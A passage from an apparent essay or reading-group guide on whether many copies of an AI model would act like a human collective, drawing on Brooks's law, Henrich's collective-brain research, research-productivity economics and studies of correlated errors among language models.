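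This calculation leaves out the work of dividing up the tasks again and testing how the new parts fit together. If that adds more than three person-months, the project will finish later than it would have without the newcomers. Brooks himself called his law an outrageous oversimplification. In 1991 Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick found in simulations that adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it further. The law also concerns people who join late, and does not imply that starting with a large team is a mistake.

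Brooks also considered whether a few excellent programmers could have replaced his huge staff on OS/360, which took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined a team of ten, each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and assumed that a small team's reduced need for communication would make them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed about ten years. IBM did the work in a few years with over a thousand people at the peak. The large organization was far less efficient per person, and Brooks thought small teams produced better designs, but only a large one could deliver the system while it was still useful.

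### Are firms already superintelligences?

No single person could have written OS/360 in a lifetime, so IBM outperformed its best member at that task. Some writers conclude that superintelligence already exists. In 2014 Ramez Naam argued that corporations had far more than human intelligence and were already working to improve themselves. His example was Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better chips, which then go into better computers. The computer designer Danny Hillis made a similar claim in 2019, describing companies and nations as hybrid superintelligences made of people and technology.

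The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bostrom's definition excludes existing firms, however capable. Firms also fail I. J. Good's test of surpassing any person at every intellectual activity. A firm could hire the world chess champion, but it would then play only about as well as the champion. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used Kasparov's victory in the game "Kasparov versus the World" to argue that human minds combine poorly on tasks like chess.

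Naam argues that firms like Intel have spent decades using their own products to improve themselves without setting off an intelligence explosion. If so, perhaps machines would not set one off either. Intel's history is good evidence about what a firm can achieve by hiring more people, giving them better tools and organizing them better. It is much weaker evidence about a system that could also improve the minds of its members, because a firm cannot copy its best engineer or make its staff think ten times faster.

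Better organization alone has produced useful but limited gains. In an experiment reported by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2013, large Indian textile firms received free advice from management consultants, and productivity in their factories rose by 17% in the first year. A firm would need more than four gains of that size in a row to double its output, but it can adopt the standard methods only once.

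## What populations and the history of science show

The Indian textile firms improved quickly because they adopted methods that others had already worked out. Inventing such methods can take a society many generations, and it must avoid losing what it already knows in the meantime. Some researchers think success at both depends mainly on how many people learn from one another.

### The collective brain

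The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna are the best-known defenders of this view. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016), they compare a society to a brain and its inventors to neurons, no single one of which is essential to a thought. They argue that most new ideas are lucky accidents, small improvements or new combinations of old ideas. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

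According to this thesis, a society's inventiveness depends on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they copy, and how much their results vary. A larger network has more lucky accidents and more ideas to combine, and is less likely to lose a skill when a few experts die.

Larger American cities produce more patents per person. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that a city's patents rise with its population to the power of about 1.27, so a city twice as large has about 2.4 times as many. But inventive people and firms move to large cities, so this overstates what size itself contributes. A sudden change in who can meet whom is better evidence. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) cites research on the American immigration quotas of 1924, which kept out many people from eastern and southern Europe. In the fields where eastern European immigrants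 had been active, patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62%. The native-born inventors were presumably as able as before, but had fewer people to learn from.

### Losing skills in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, with some 24 kinds of tools. Mainland Australians had hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians had lost skills because there were too few of them to preserve difficult ones. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, a little after fish bones, which had once been common.

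Henrich's model of how this could happen has four steps:

1. Each generation has *N* learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before.
2. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills.
3. Learners make different mistakes, and β measures how much their results vary. Through luck or experiment, a few do better than the person they copied.
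4. The best of them becomes the person whom the next generation copies.

In each generation, average skill therefore changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from learning from the best person, who is likely to be further above average in a larger group.

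Suppose β is 1 and α is 8 for a hard skill. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.9 per generation, but with 800 it falls by 0.7. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 learners for a typical craft, leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. For an easier skill, with α at 5, average skill would still rise by 2.3 per generation. The skill holds steady when

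*N* = e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>

which is about 1,700 people for the hard skill and 83 for the easy one. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while its easier ones improve, and Tasmania's stone tools did improve slightly as its bone tools disappeared. The model also explains why nobody brought the lost skills back for good. Someone might reinvent one, but too few people would copy it for the next generation's best version to be as good.

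Because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*, a tenfold increase in population always adds 2.3β per generation, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from one million to ten million. Better teaching that reduced α by 2.3β would help just as much.

One rival explanation is that fishing and sewn clothing were not worth the effort in Tasmania's climate. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals and birds. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

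Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They point out that people in small societies often learn crafts from their parents rather than from the best craftsman. In their simulations, population size made no difference to skill if everyone learned only from a parent or copied whatever was most common. This objection is serious, but it holds only if hardly anyone seeks out experts. Henrich had already shown that when some learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same.

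Their objection about Tasmania itself is stronger. Bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians kept making baskets and bark canoes, which were harder to make. Even the evidence about fishing is doubtful, since the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear in the record after fish bones stop, and that whether the Tasmanians lost so many mainland tools or never had them, their absence needs explaining.

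But if they never had them, there was no loss for his model to explain. A small population might invent less, and an isolated one cannot borrow its neighbours' inventions. Tasmania is therefore reasonable evidence that contact with other people matters, but weak evidence that skills decay when a population falls below a threshold size.

### Comparing toolkits

A comparison of many societies should be more informative than a single island. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted each group's tools and the working parts of each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley cites a stick for prying clams off a reef, which had one part, and a baited crab trap, which had 16. Larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Hawaii, with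 275,000 people, had 71 tools, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13, so a population 250 times as large had only about five and a half times as many tools.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same relationship among 40 farming and herding groups, but most other tests have not. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of running out of food. The two studies above supported an effect of population, and the other six did not. In four of those six, only measures of environmental risk predicted how complex the tools were.

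Both positive studies concern people who produced food. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) notes a suggestion that population may matter more for them than for hunter-gatherers, possibly because larger farming societies can support specialists. A full-time boatbuilder gets more practice, which could improve the boats even if nobody has more people to copy. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither positive study accounted for this. The results also depend on how "complex" is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population has a much smaller effect in such models if complexity means how much a tool's parts depend on one another.

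### Generations in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more valuable but more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were more likely to preserve both skills and to improve them.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse than their size should have allowed. Derex and colleagues (2014), in a published reply, estimated that a player had an 80% chance of making only the arrowhead by the end. If players were independent, at least one person would still be making nets in 36% of pairs but in 97% of groups of 16. The results for every group size were compatible with this calculation. Individuals in larger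 groups also made nets slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger groups therefore did better mostly because they had more people who might still make nets. That is enough for the collective brain thesis, since others can learn from the one person who still has the skill.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues tested learning over ten laboratory generations. In one experiment, participants learned to tie climbing knots from members of the previous generation. Some could learn from five people and others from only one. By the end, the worst participant in the five-person condition outperformed the best in the one-person condition.

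An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students build planes over eight generations. Those who saw one earlier plane improved the average flight by 1.21 metres. Those who saw two improved it by an insignificant 0.22 metres, and those who saw four did not improve it at all. Larger groups included better planes, but the next generation copied them less accurately. In the knot experiment, participants could see everyone's scores and study only the best, whereas these students had to look at every plane they were shown. Fay and colleagues suspect that this overloaded their memory, though the planes also became more complicated in larger groups. Extra people seem to help a learner only when the learner can easily find the best one to copy.

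Too much contact can also slow progress, because everyone may adopt the same early solution. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that large groups with only partial contact between subgroups produced the most complex virtual tools. Henrich and Muthukrishna suggest that this problem affected cars. Over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900 were electric, but Ford's Model T was so much cheaper and had so much more range that electric cars almost disappeared for a century.

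### Better brains or more culture?

These results bear on why people dominate other animals. Bostrom mainly credits better individual brains. If he is right, the history of our species suggests that a further improvement in quality could be enormously valuable. Henrich mainly credits accumulated culture, which would suggest that connecting more minds could be enormously valuable. "For producing fancy tools and complexity, it's better to be social than smart," he told the journalist Ed Yong (*United We Improve*, 2013).

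The isolated hunter-gatherer bands that Bostrom cites also inherit knowledge, so they do not settle the question. People who lack such knowledge often do badly. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They had eaten nardoo, a local plant, but had not prepared it in the way that makes it safe to live on. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

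This shows that a human brain is not enough, but it does not show that culture alone is enough, since a chimpanzee could have lived with the Yandruwandha for years without learning to prepare nardoo. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves include clever ancestors among the conditions for accumulating culture, because copying is useful only when others know something worth copying. On their account, brains and culture then grew together, because a brain that could store more knowledge became more useful as knowledge grew.

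Evidence that could separate the two explanations has to hold one constant and vary the other:

- *The same culture with different brains.* In the twentieth century, several families raised young chimpanzees at home, some of them alongside a child. The chimpanzees learned to use cups and spoons but not to talk, which supports Bostrom.
- *The same brains with different cultures.* Human brains probably stopped growing about 200,000 years ago, but almost all technology is more recent. This supports Henrich, unless the brain's organization changed in ways that skulls do not show.
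- *Similar brains with different group sizes.* Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours but made simpler tools. Henrich suspects that this was because they lived in smaller, more scattered groups. If archaeologists found that well-connected Neanderthals had made tools as complex as those of modern humans, his explanation would be much stronger.
- *Experiments that vary both.* Derex and Boyd compared people with simple learning programs, and found that human reasoning was important for producing innovations. But groups still made more complex tools than any isolated person could in the same time.

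The first two results are compatible because they explain different things. Individual brains explain why people can accumulate culture and chimpanzees cannot, while accumulated culture explains most of the difference between people today and people 50,000 years ago. The Tasmanians fit both explanations, since they had far fewer tools than their neighbours but far more than any other animal.

Even if Bostrom is right about the past, a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes this objection in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, another reading-group guide to Bostrom's book.

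### More researchers for the same progress

Modern science has a larger and better-connected population than any earlier society. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom (who also led the textile study), Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured what the extra researchers have achieved by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers. They estimated that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

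For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. By 2014, keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, growth per researcher halves every 13 years, and the country must double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

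Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages. A 35% increase in the number of transistors on a chip added about 800 transistors in 1971, but hundreds of millions in 2014. Researchers have become far more productive if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Percentages are the right measure for judging whether growth will continue, because living standards also grow by percentages. But the percentages do not show that today's researchers are less capable or less hardworking.

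### What λ is for human research

Growth per researcher can fall because each further improvement is harder, or because extra researchers duplicate work and get in one another's way. The parallelization exponent λ measures the second effect. If λ is 1, 18 times as many researchers do 18 times as much useful research, so keeping up the pace of chip improvement must have become 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, they do only 4.2 times as much, so the work must have become only 4.2 times harder. Rising difficulty and poor coordination would then each account for a factor of 4.2. Poor coordination could explain the whole decline only if λ were zero, meaning the extra researchers had contributed nothing.

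The long-run trend cannot show which of these is right, because every value of λ fits it equally well if difficulty is assumed to increase at a suitable rate. To estimate λ, economists need cases where research effort varies but the difficulty of the problems does not. One approach compares firms' research spending with the patents they obtain. In a 1993 review of such studies, the economist Samuel Kortum reported exponents from 0.1 to 0.6, which means that doubling spending raised the number of patents by 7% to 52%.

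These values probably underestimate λ. Patents differ greatly in value, and some inventions are never patented. Extra spending also doesn't increase the number of researchers proportionally. Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that much of an increase in American government research funding went into higher pay for existing scientists and engineers. Economists' growth models commonly assume a λ between 0.5 and 1, though this is partly a matter of judgement. Toby Ord's range for AI agents, 0.5 to 0.7, falls within those bounds.

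### Small and large teams

A single exponent also hides differences in the kind of work that gets done. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined over 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether later authors treated a work as a new starting point or as an addition to earlier work, and used the formula

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

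Here *a* is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The score runs from 1, for a work that completely displaces its predecessors, to −1, for one that people always cite alongside them. A paper with *a* = 60, *b* = 20 and *c* = 20 scores 0.4.

Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, and large teams tended to develop existing ideas. A lone author was about as likely as a team of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. The difference remained among papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so it does not arise only because unusual people prefer to work alone.

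One weakness of the score is that a longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's references, which tends to raise *b* and *c*. If large teams write longer lists, their work will look less disruptive than it is. Disruption is also not the same as value. Albert Einstein, working alone, predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and a collaboration of about a thousand people detected them a century later. A field that replaced all its small teams with large ones might publish just as much but have fewer new starting points.

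### Harder problems or poor coordination?

Better organization could recover much of the lost productivity if the cause is poor coordination, but if problems are getting harder, newcomers of equal ability will find them just as hard however well organized they are. The commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about the cause. One counted significant advances and estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organization, because the number of papers has grown much faster than anyone's capacity to read them.

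Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the problems had become harder. The first experiments needed only a flake of graphene with a few wires attached, and led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking perfectly clean sheets of graphene and another material, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the base beneath. He also thought it very unlikely that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, as seems to follow if extra scientists add nothing.

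Systematic evidence supports both explanations. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones reported that American inventors were getting older at their first patent, by more than half a year per decade, and were becoming more specialized. Both trends would be expected if there is more to learn before reaching the frontier. On the other side, a 2021 study of 90 million papers by Johan Chu and James Evans found that in larger fields, citations increasingly go to papers that are already famous, and new papers rarely join them. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that after a leading life scientist died unexpectedly early, outsiders published about 8% more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The death had not made the field's problems easier, so something about the field's organization had probably been keeping outsiders away.

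Fields that stop growing can help distinguish the two explanations. If problems get harder as more is discovered, output per researcher should keep falling even when the number of researchers stays constant. If the cause is crowding, which depends on how many people are working now, output per researcher should level off when the field stops growing and recover if it shrinks. Sudden increases in funding also help. If output per researcher drops within a year or two of the increase, the likely cause is crowding or less experienced recruits, because the field has not had time to use up its easier problems.

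## Which findings about people carry over to AI copies

A finding about human groups applies to AI copies only if the condition that produced it also holds for them. Some causes of crowding in science would not affect copies, such as the need to train recruits in a growing field, because a copy of a trained model can start work at once. Other causes could affect copies more than people. Scientists in large fields tend to cite the same famous papers, and copies with identical weights may be even more inclined to pursue the same ideas.

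### Training newcomers and keeping skills

Brooks's law depends partly on the time it takes to train newcomers. In his example of a late project, adding two newcomers saved a little over two weeks. If they had needed no training, the team of five would have finished the remaining nine person-months of work in 1.8 months instead of three, saving about five weeks. AI copies would not need this training, but they would still have to divide the work again and check that the new parts fit together, so the law would still apply to them, but more weakly.

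The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea much further in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies staffed entirely by AIs that can do any human job. Such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, or a whole team that had worked well together. It would pay for training once, however many copies it ran, so it could afford to give each one the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

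Today's copies learn less from their work than Patel's would. Genewein and colleagues note that the weights of current models stay fixed after training, and that researchers are still trying to build models that learn continually. A copy therefore keeps what it learns on the job in its notes and in the text it is working from. The owner can duplicate these exactly, but combining the experience of many copies is harder. If a hundred copies each spend a month with different customers, the owner can give any of them another's complete memory, but probably not all hundred memories at once.

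Genewein and colleagues suggest that copies could replay one another's records or, because their weights are identical, pool the changes that training would make to those weights. They caution that watching someone else make decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. A record may omit what the other copy knew when it acted.

In Henrich's model, small populations lose skills partly because people copy them imperfectly. Exact copying also reduces this loss to zero, so the population needed to preserve a skill falls below one. A stored file is enough, as long as its owner keeps it and has an AI model that can use it.

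But in the model, skill improves only because learners vary, so it would never improve if the copies also behaved identically. Differences between copies have to come from randomness in how they choose tokens, different assignments or deliberate experiments.

### A centre that can talk to everyone

A human manager can deal directly with only a few people, so large organizations need many layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might almost literally be able to "talk" to every employee, which would make most of these layers unnecessary. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned.

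If each of 200,000 workers wrote a 500-word report every day, one person would need about three and a half working years to read a single day's reports. Many copies of a model could read them all within the day. But if each copy can attend to a million tokens at once, it can hold only about 1,500 reports, so the job would take about 133 copies, each of which would then have to summarize its share for the centre. This is still a hierarchy, and summaries still omit details, but it has two layers instead of perhaps ten.

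*AgentFugue* (2026) found a similar limit in a small experiment. Up to eight copies of a Qwen model worked on difficult web research and shared their findings through a common store. As the group grew, each copy needed fewer searches because it could build on the others' work. The copies' average accuracy rose quickly at first but leveled off at about five copies, apparently because each had taken in as much useful material as it could. The students who built paper planes also stopped benefiting when they had too many earlier planes to study.

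Very easy communication might even have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form abstract ideas partly because they can communicate so little information at a time. Machines that can exchange everything may have less need to work out what matters. Patel raises a similar possibility in a footnote, but mainly predicts that copies will share their internal states directly and almost never misunderstand one another.

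The economist Phil Trammell (2026) also expects machines to be easier to coordinate. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, he points out that new copies can start with the same context as existing ones and share code and experiment logs without years of education. Replacing human researchers could therefore bring a large one-time improvement. After that, the number of copies a project could use would grow only as fast as the methods for dividing and recombining work improved.

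### Shared goals

Employees often have goals that differ from their company's, such as a larger department or an easier week. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and Patel argues that it would disappear inside a firm of copies that all wanted the firm to succeed. Trammell adds that AI researchers would presumably not leave to found competitors, and in some growth models their staying would speed up technological progress considerably.

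Copies with identical weights can have different aims, because an agent's aims also depend on its instructions. The copies that ported Bun disrupted one another's work even though they were all on the same project. The agents on MoltBook mostly ignored one another because they had no common task.

If the shared aim is mistaken, copies may also be less likely than people to object. Patel accepts that a very large firm could lose touch with what its customers want, but expects profits and losses to correct this. Copying would remove many conflicts within the firm, but the essay predicts a worse principal-agent problem between the AI managers and the shareholders, because the managers would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know roughly as much as they do now.

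### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Copies fall furthest short of people in the independence of their errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions with numerical answers that can only be estimated, then averaged the 2.5 million responses in teams of up to 30 copies. Across the questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.91, and a team of 30 typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the answers had been centred on the truth, averaging would have removed 74% to 79% of the error.

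The copies were independent in the narrower sense that their answers to any one question varied randomly around the model's usual answer. But that usual answer was often wrong. If the true number is a million and the copies' guesses all lie between 80,000 and 120,000, averaging them cannot correct the error. Galton's crowd succeeded because its guesses were centred almost exactly on the ox's weight.

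Discussion did not help the copies either. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Similarly, Lorenz's students moved closer to agreement when they saw one another's guesses, but the group did not become more accurate. The models had their reasoning modes switched off, so stronger models would probably make smaller errors, but that would be an improvement in quality and would not make the remaining errors independent.

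Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. In the same experiment, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 349 models answered one large set of multiple-choice questions and 71 answered another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

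Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. But the pattern suggests that better models will not automatically be more independent of one another.

Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their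 errors had been independent.

### Are people more independent?

People make shared mistakes too. Kohli estimates that a panel of people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favours people, because whatever answer most of 100 people had chosen was counted as correct, even if it was a mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. But the human values come from other research, and this way of measuring errors can make any cautious forecasters look alike. If two people answer 50% to every question, their errors are identical, even if neither copied the other or made the same mistake in reasoning. The true difference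 between models and people is probably smaller than the gap between these numbers.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) is more useful because people and models judged the same 999 images, in a test of detecting AI-made legal evidence. Four models tended to be right about the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. This suggests that adding people to a group of models brings in judgements that another model would not, though it does not show how independent people are of one another.

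### Do they have the same ideas?

A group looking for new ideas can tolerate many mistakes if its members try different things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

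Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody gave people the same requests for comparison, and that answers to one request are bound to look similar. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity between 20% and 32% of the time. They still found a lot of repetition. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. The rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, and different prompts made the models' answers more varied. Models can evidently produce other ideas but seldom do unless prompted differently.

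*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. GPT-4's ideas for student products were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top 10% by customers' interest in buying them, but they were more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas. Combining models from several companies, or giving a model random personas, brought the variety almost up to the human level. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 did too, although some areas that people explored remained hard for AI to reach. In this kind of brainstorming, the loss of diversity seems easy to repair.

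A lack of variety may be harder to repair in science. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five models and five ways of organizing agents. Within a field of research, the ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. Even ideas from two different models were, on average, closer together than two human papers. Mathematics was the only exception among 12 broad fields.

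The agents started from small sets of related papers, which probably narrowed their ideas. Four of the five models were small, but that does not explain the result, because the most capable model, GPT-5.4, fell furthest below the human level.

Telling copies to be different is not always enough. In *TIDE* (2026), agents that searched separately for problems in workspaces and software repositories kept finding the same obvious ones. Telling later agents what the others had already found worked better than telling them to look for what the others would miss. Copies can easily share their findings in a log, so their advantage in communication can partly make up for their lack of diversity.

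### An Einstein and a Bohr

Trammell uses the history of physics to explain why diversity matters. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as intelligent as Albert Einstein, they would share much the same biases. A hundred Einsteins might therefore have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein helped found the theory but never accepted that nature was fundamentally random, while Bohr defended it against his objections for decades. A hundred Einsteins might have spent much of that time looking for a theory without randomness.

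Nobody can test this, and one model can argue both sides if asked. But Bohr pursued his side for years because he believed it, and a copy that argues it on request may not do the same.

Trammell nevertheless expects AI teams to become more diverse than human ones. Artificial neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so developers could train copies further in different ways and let them keep learning from different experiences. This seems feasible, but it depends on what developers choose to do. The trend so far is mixed. Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied product ideas from newer models, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

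Diversity also helps only if it doesn't reduce ability much. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed teams needed fewer members to match 16 identical agents. In the estimation experiment, mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. A developer whose best model is clearly ahead may therefore do better by varying copies of that model than by adding weaker ones.

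Specialization would be one way to vary AI copies. People specialize largely because learning a subject takes years, whereas a model begins with knowledge of many subjects and so has less to gain. Genewein and colleagues say that specialization in today's AI teams is "often superficial", since it usually means giving the same general model different instructions. Most of these teams' gains come from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can achieve beyond that.

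Patel expects future copies to have different complex skills but mostly the same factual knowledge, because facts take so little space to store. If so, specialist copies would understand one another better than human specialists do, but they would lack one of the main sources of diversity in human teams.

### Will the next rise in intelligence be social?

Evans and colleagues predict that the next leap in intelligence will come from societies of people and agents, and they cite history in support. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could do more than any member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to know how the accounts helped run the economy. The new societies would also need institutions to assign roles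 and organize disagreement, as a courtroom does.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply from 2026, the network scientist Petter Holme objects that groups also produce collective stupidity, citing public debates about AI and the diminishing returns of academic science. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to its present level of knowledge, but stupidity now cancels out any further gain. If so, societies of agents trained on human knowledge might get no further than people have. Holme does not claim to know which account is right, and recommends that researchers find out before going ahead. Holme also recommends that they stop relying on analogies with human society, and admits to having relied on them too.

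The diminishing returns of science are weak evidence for collective stupidity, because problems may have become harder. Holme's objection to analogies is stronger. The social steps that Evans and colleagues describe connected people with different lives and knowledge, but copies of one model start with the same knowledge, including much of what human culture has accumulated, which they learned from its writings. Pooling what they already know would therefore add little, so a society of copies has to gain from new experience and good organization.

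Evans and colleagues rely on more than the number of agents. They recommend including people in these societies and spending as much effort on institutions as on agents. The evidence on shared errors supports both recommendations, but it gives much less support to the idea that a society of near-identical agents would repeat the earlier rises in human intelligence.

The table applies these findings to copies of a single model:

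| Finding about people | Does it apply to copies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging many separate guesses removes much of the error | Not transferable | Copies share most of their error |
| Seeing others' answers can create agreement without accuracy | Transferable | Debate reduced the spread of answers but not the shared error |
| Teams gain when members know different things | Doubtful | Copies start with the same knowledge, but can gather different information |
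| Larger populations have more new ideas | Doubtful | More attempts help, but copies tend to repeat the obvious ones |
| Members learn from others only if they can take in the best work | Transferable | Each copy can attend to only so much text |
| Large organizations need many layers of management | Doubtful | A model reads far more than a manager, but summaries are still necessary |
| Members' private interests conflict with the group's | Doubtful | Copies have no separate careers, but instructions can conflict |
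| Newcomers need long training | Not transferable | A copy starts with the original's skills and notes |
| Adding workers can delay a late project | Doubtful | Training time disappears, but the work of dividing and testing remains |
| Small groups lose difficult skills when experts die | Not transferable | Exact copies preserve skills if the owner keeps the files |
| Specialization makes a group more capable | Doubtful | Today's specialists are mostly one model with different instructions |

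## How to combine speed, numbers and quality in a forecast

Copies of a model share some strengths of human groups and lack others, so the number of copies is not enough to judge a forecast. Readers also need to know how fast each copy works, how good its ideas are, how well the copies work together and how much of the job is waiting.

### A country of geniuses

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". After training such a model, a company could use the same chips to run millions of copies. Each would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses. He thought powerful AI might be only a year or two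 away, though it could take considerably longer. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that it might be the most serious threat to national security in a century.

The scenario combines all three forms of superintelligence, but most of its effect would have to come from speed and quality. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, so 50 million copies would be five or six times as many. If the copies were no better or faster than people, and λ were 0.6, research would become about 2.8 times as productive. The gain would be larger if the copies spread out over problems nobody works on now, but it could not exceed a factor of five or six unless λ were above 1.

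Current models write about 10 to 100 times as fast as humans, but the port of Bun suggests that they don't yet finish most work that much faster. Running copies faster also uses chips that could run more copies. If the price of Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode reflects its use of hardware, a company that ran every copy 2.5 times as fast could run only a fifth as many.

The claim about quality is the hardest to check. Amodei's geniuses would surpass the best people in most fields, but the evidence so far comes mainly from mathematics, programming and other work where a program can test the result.

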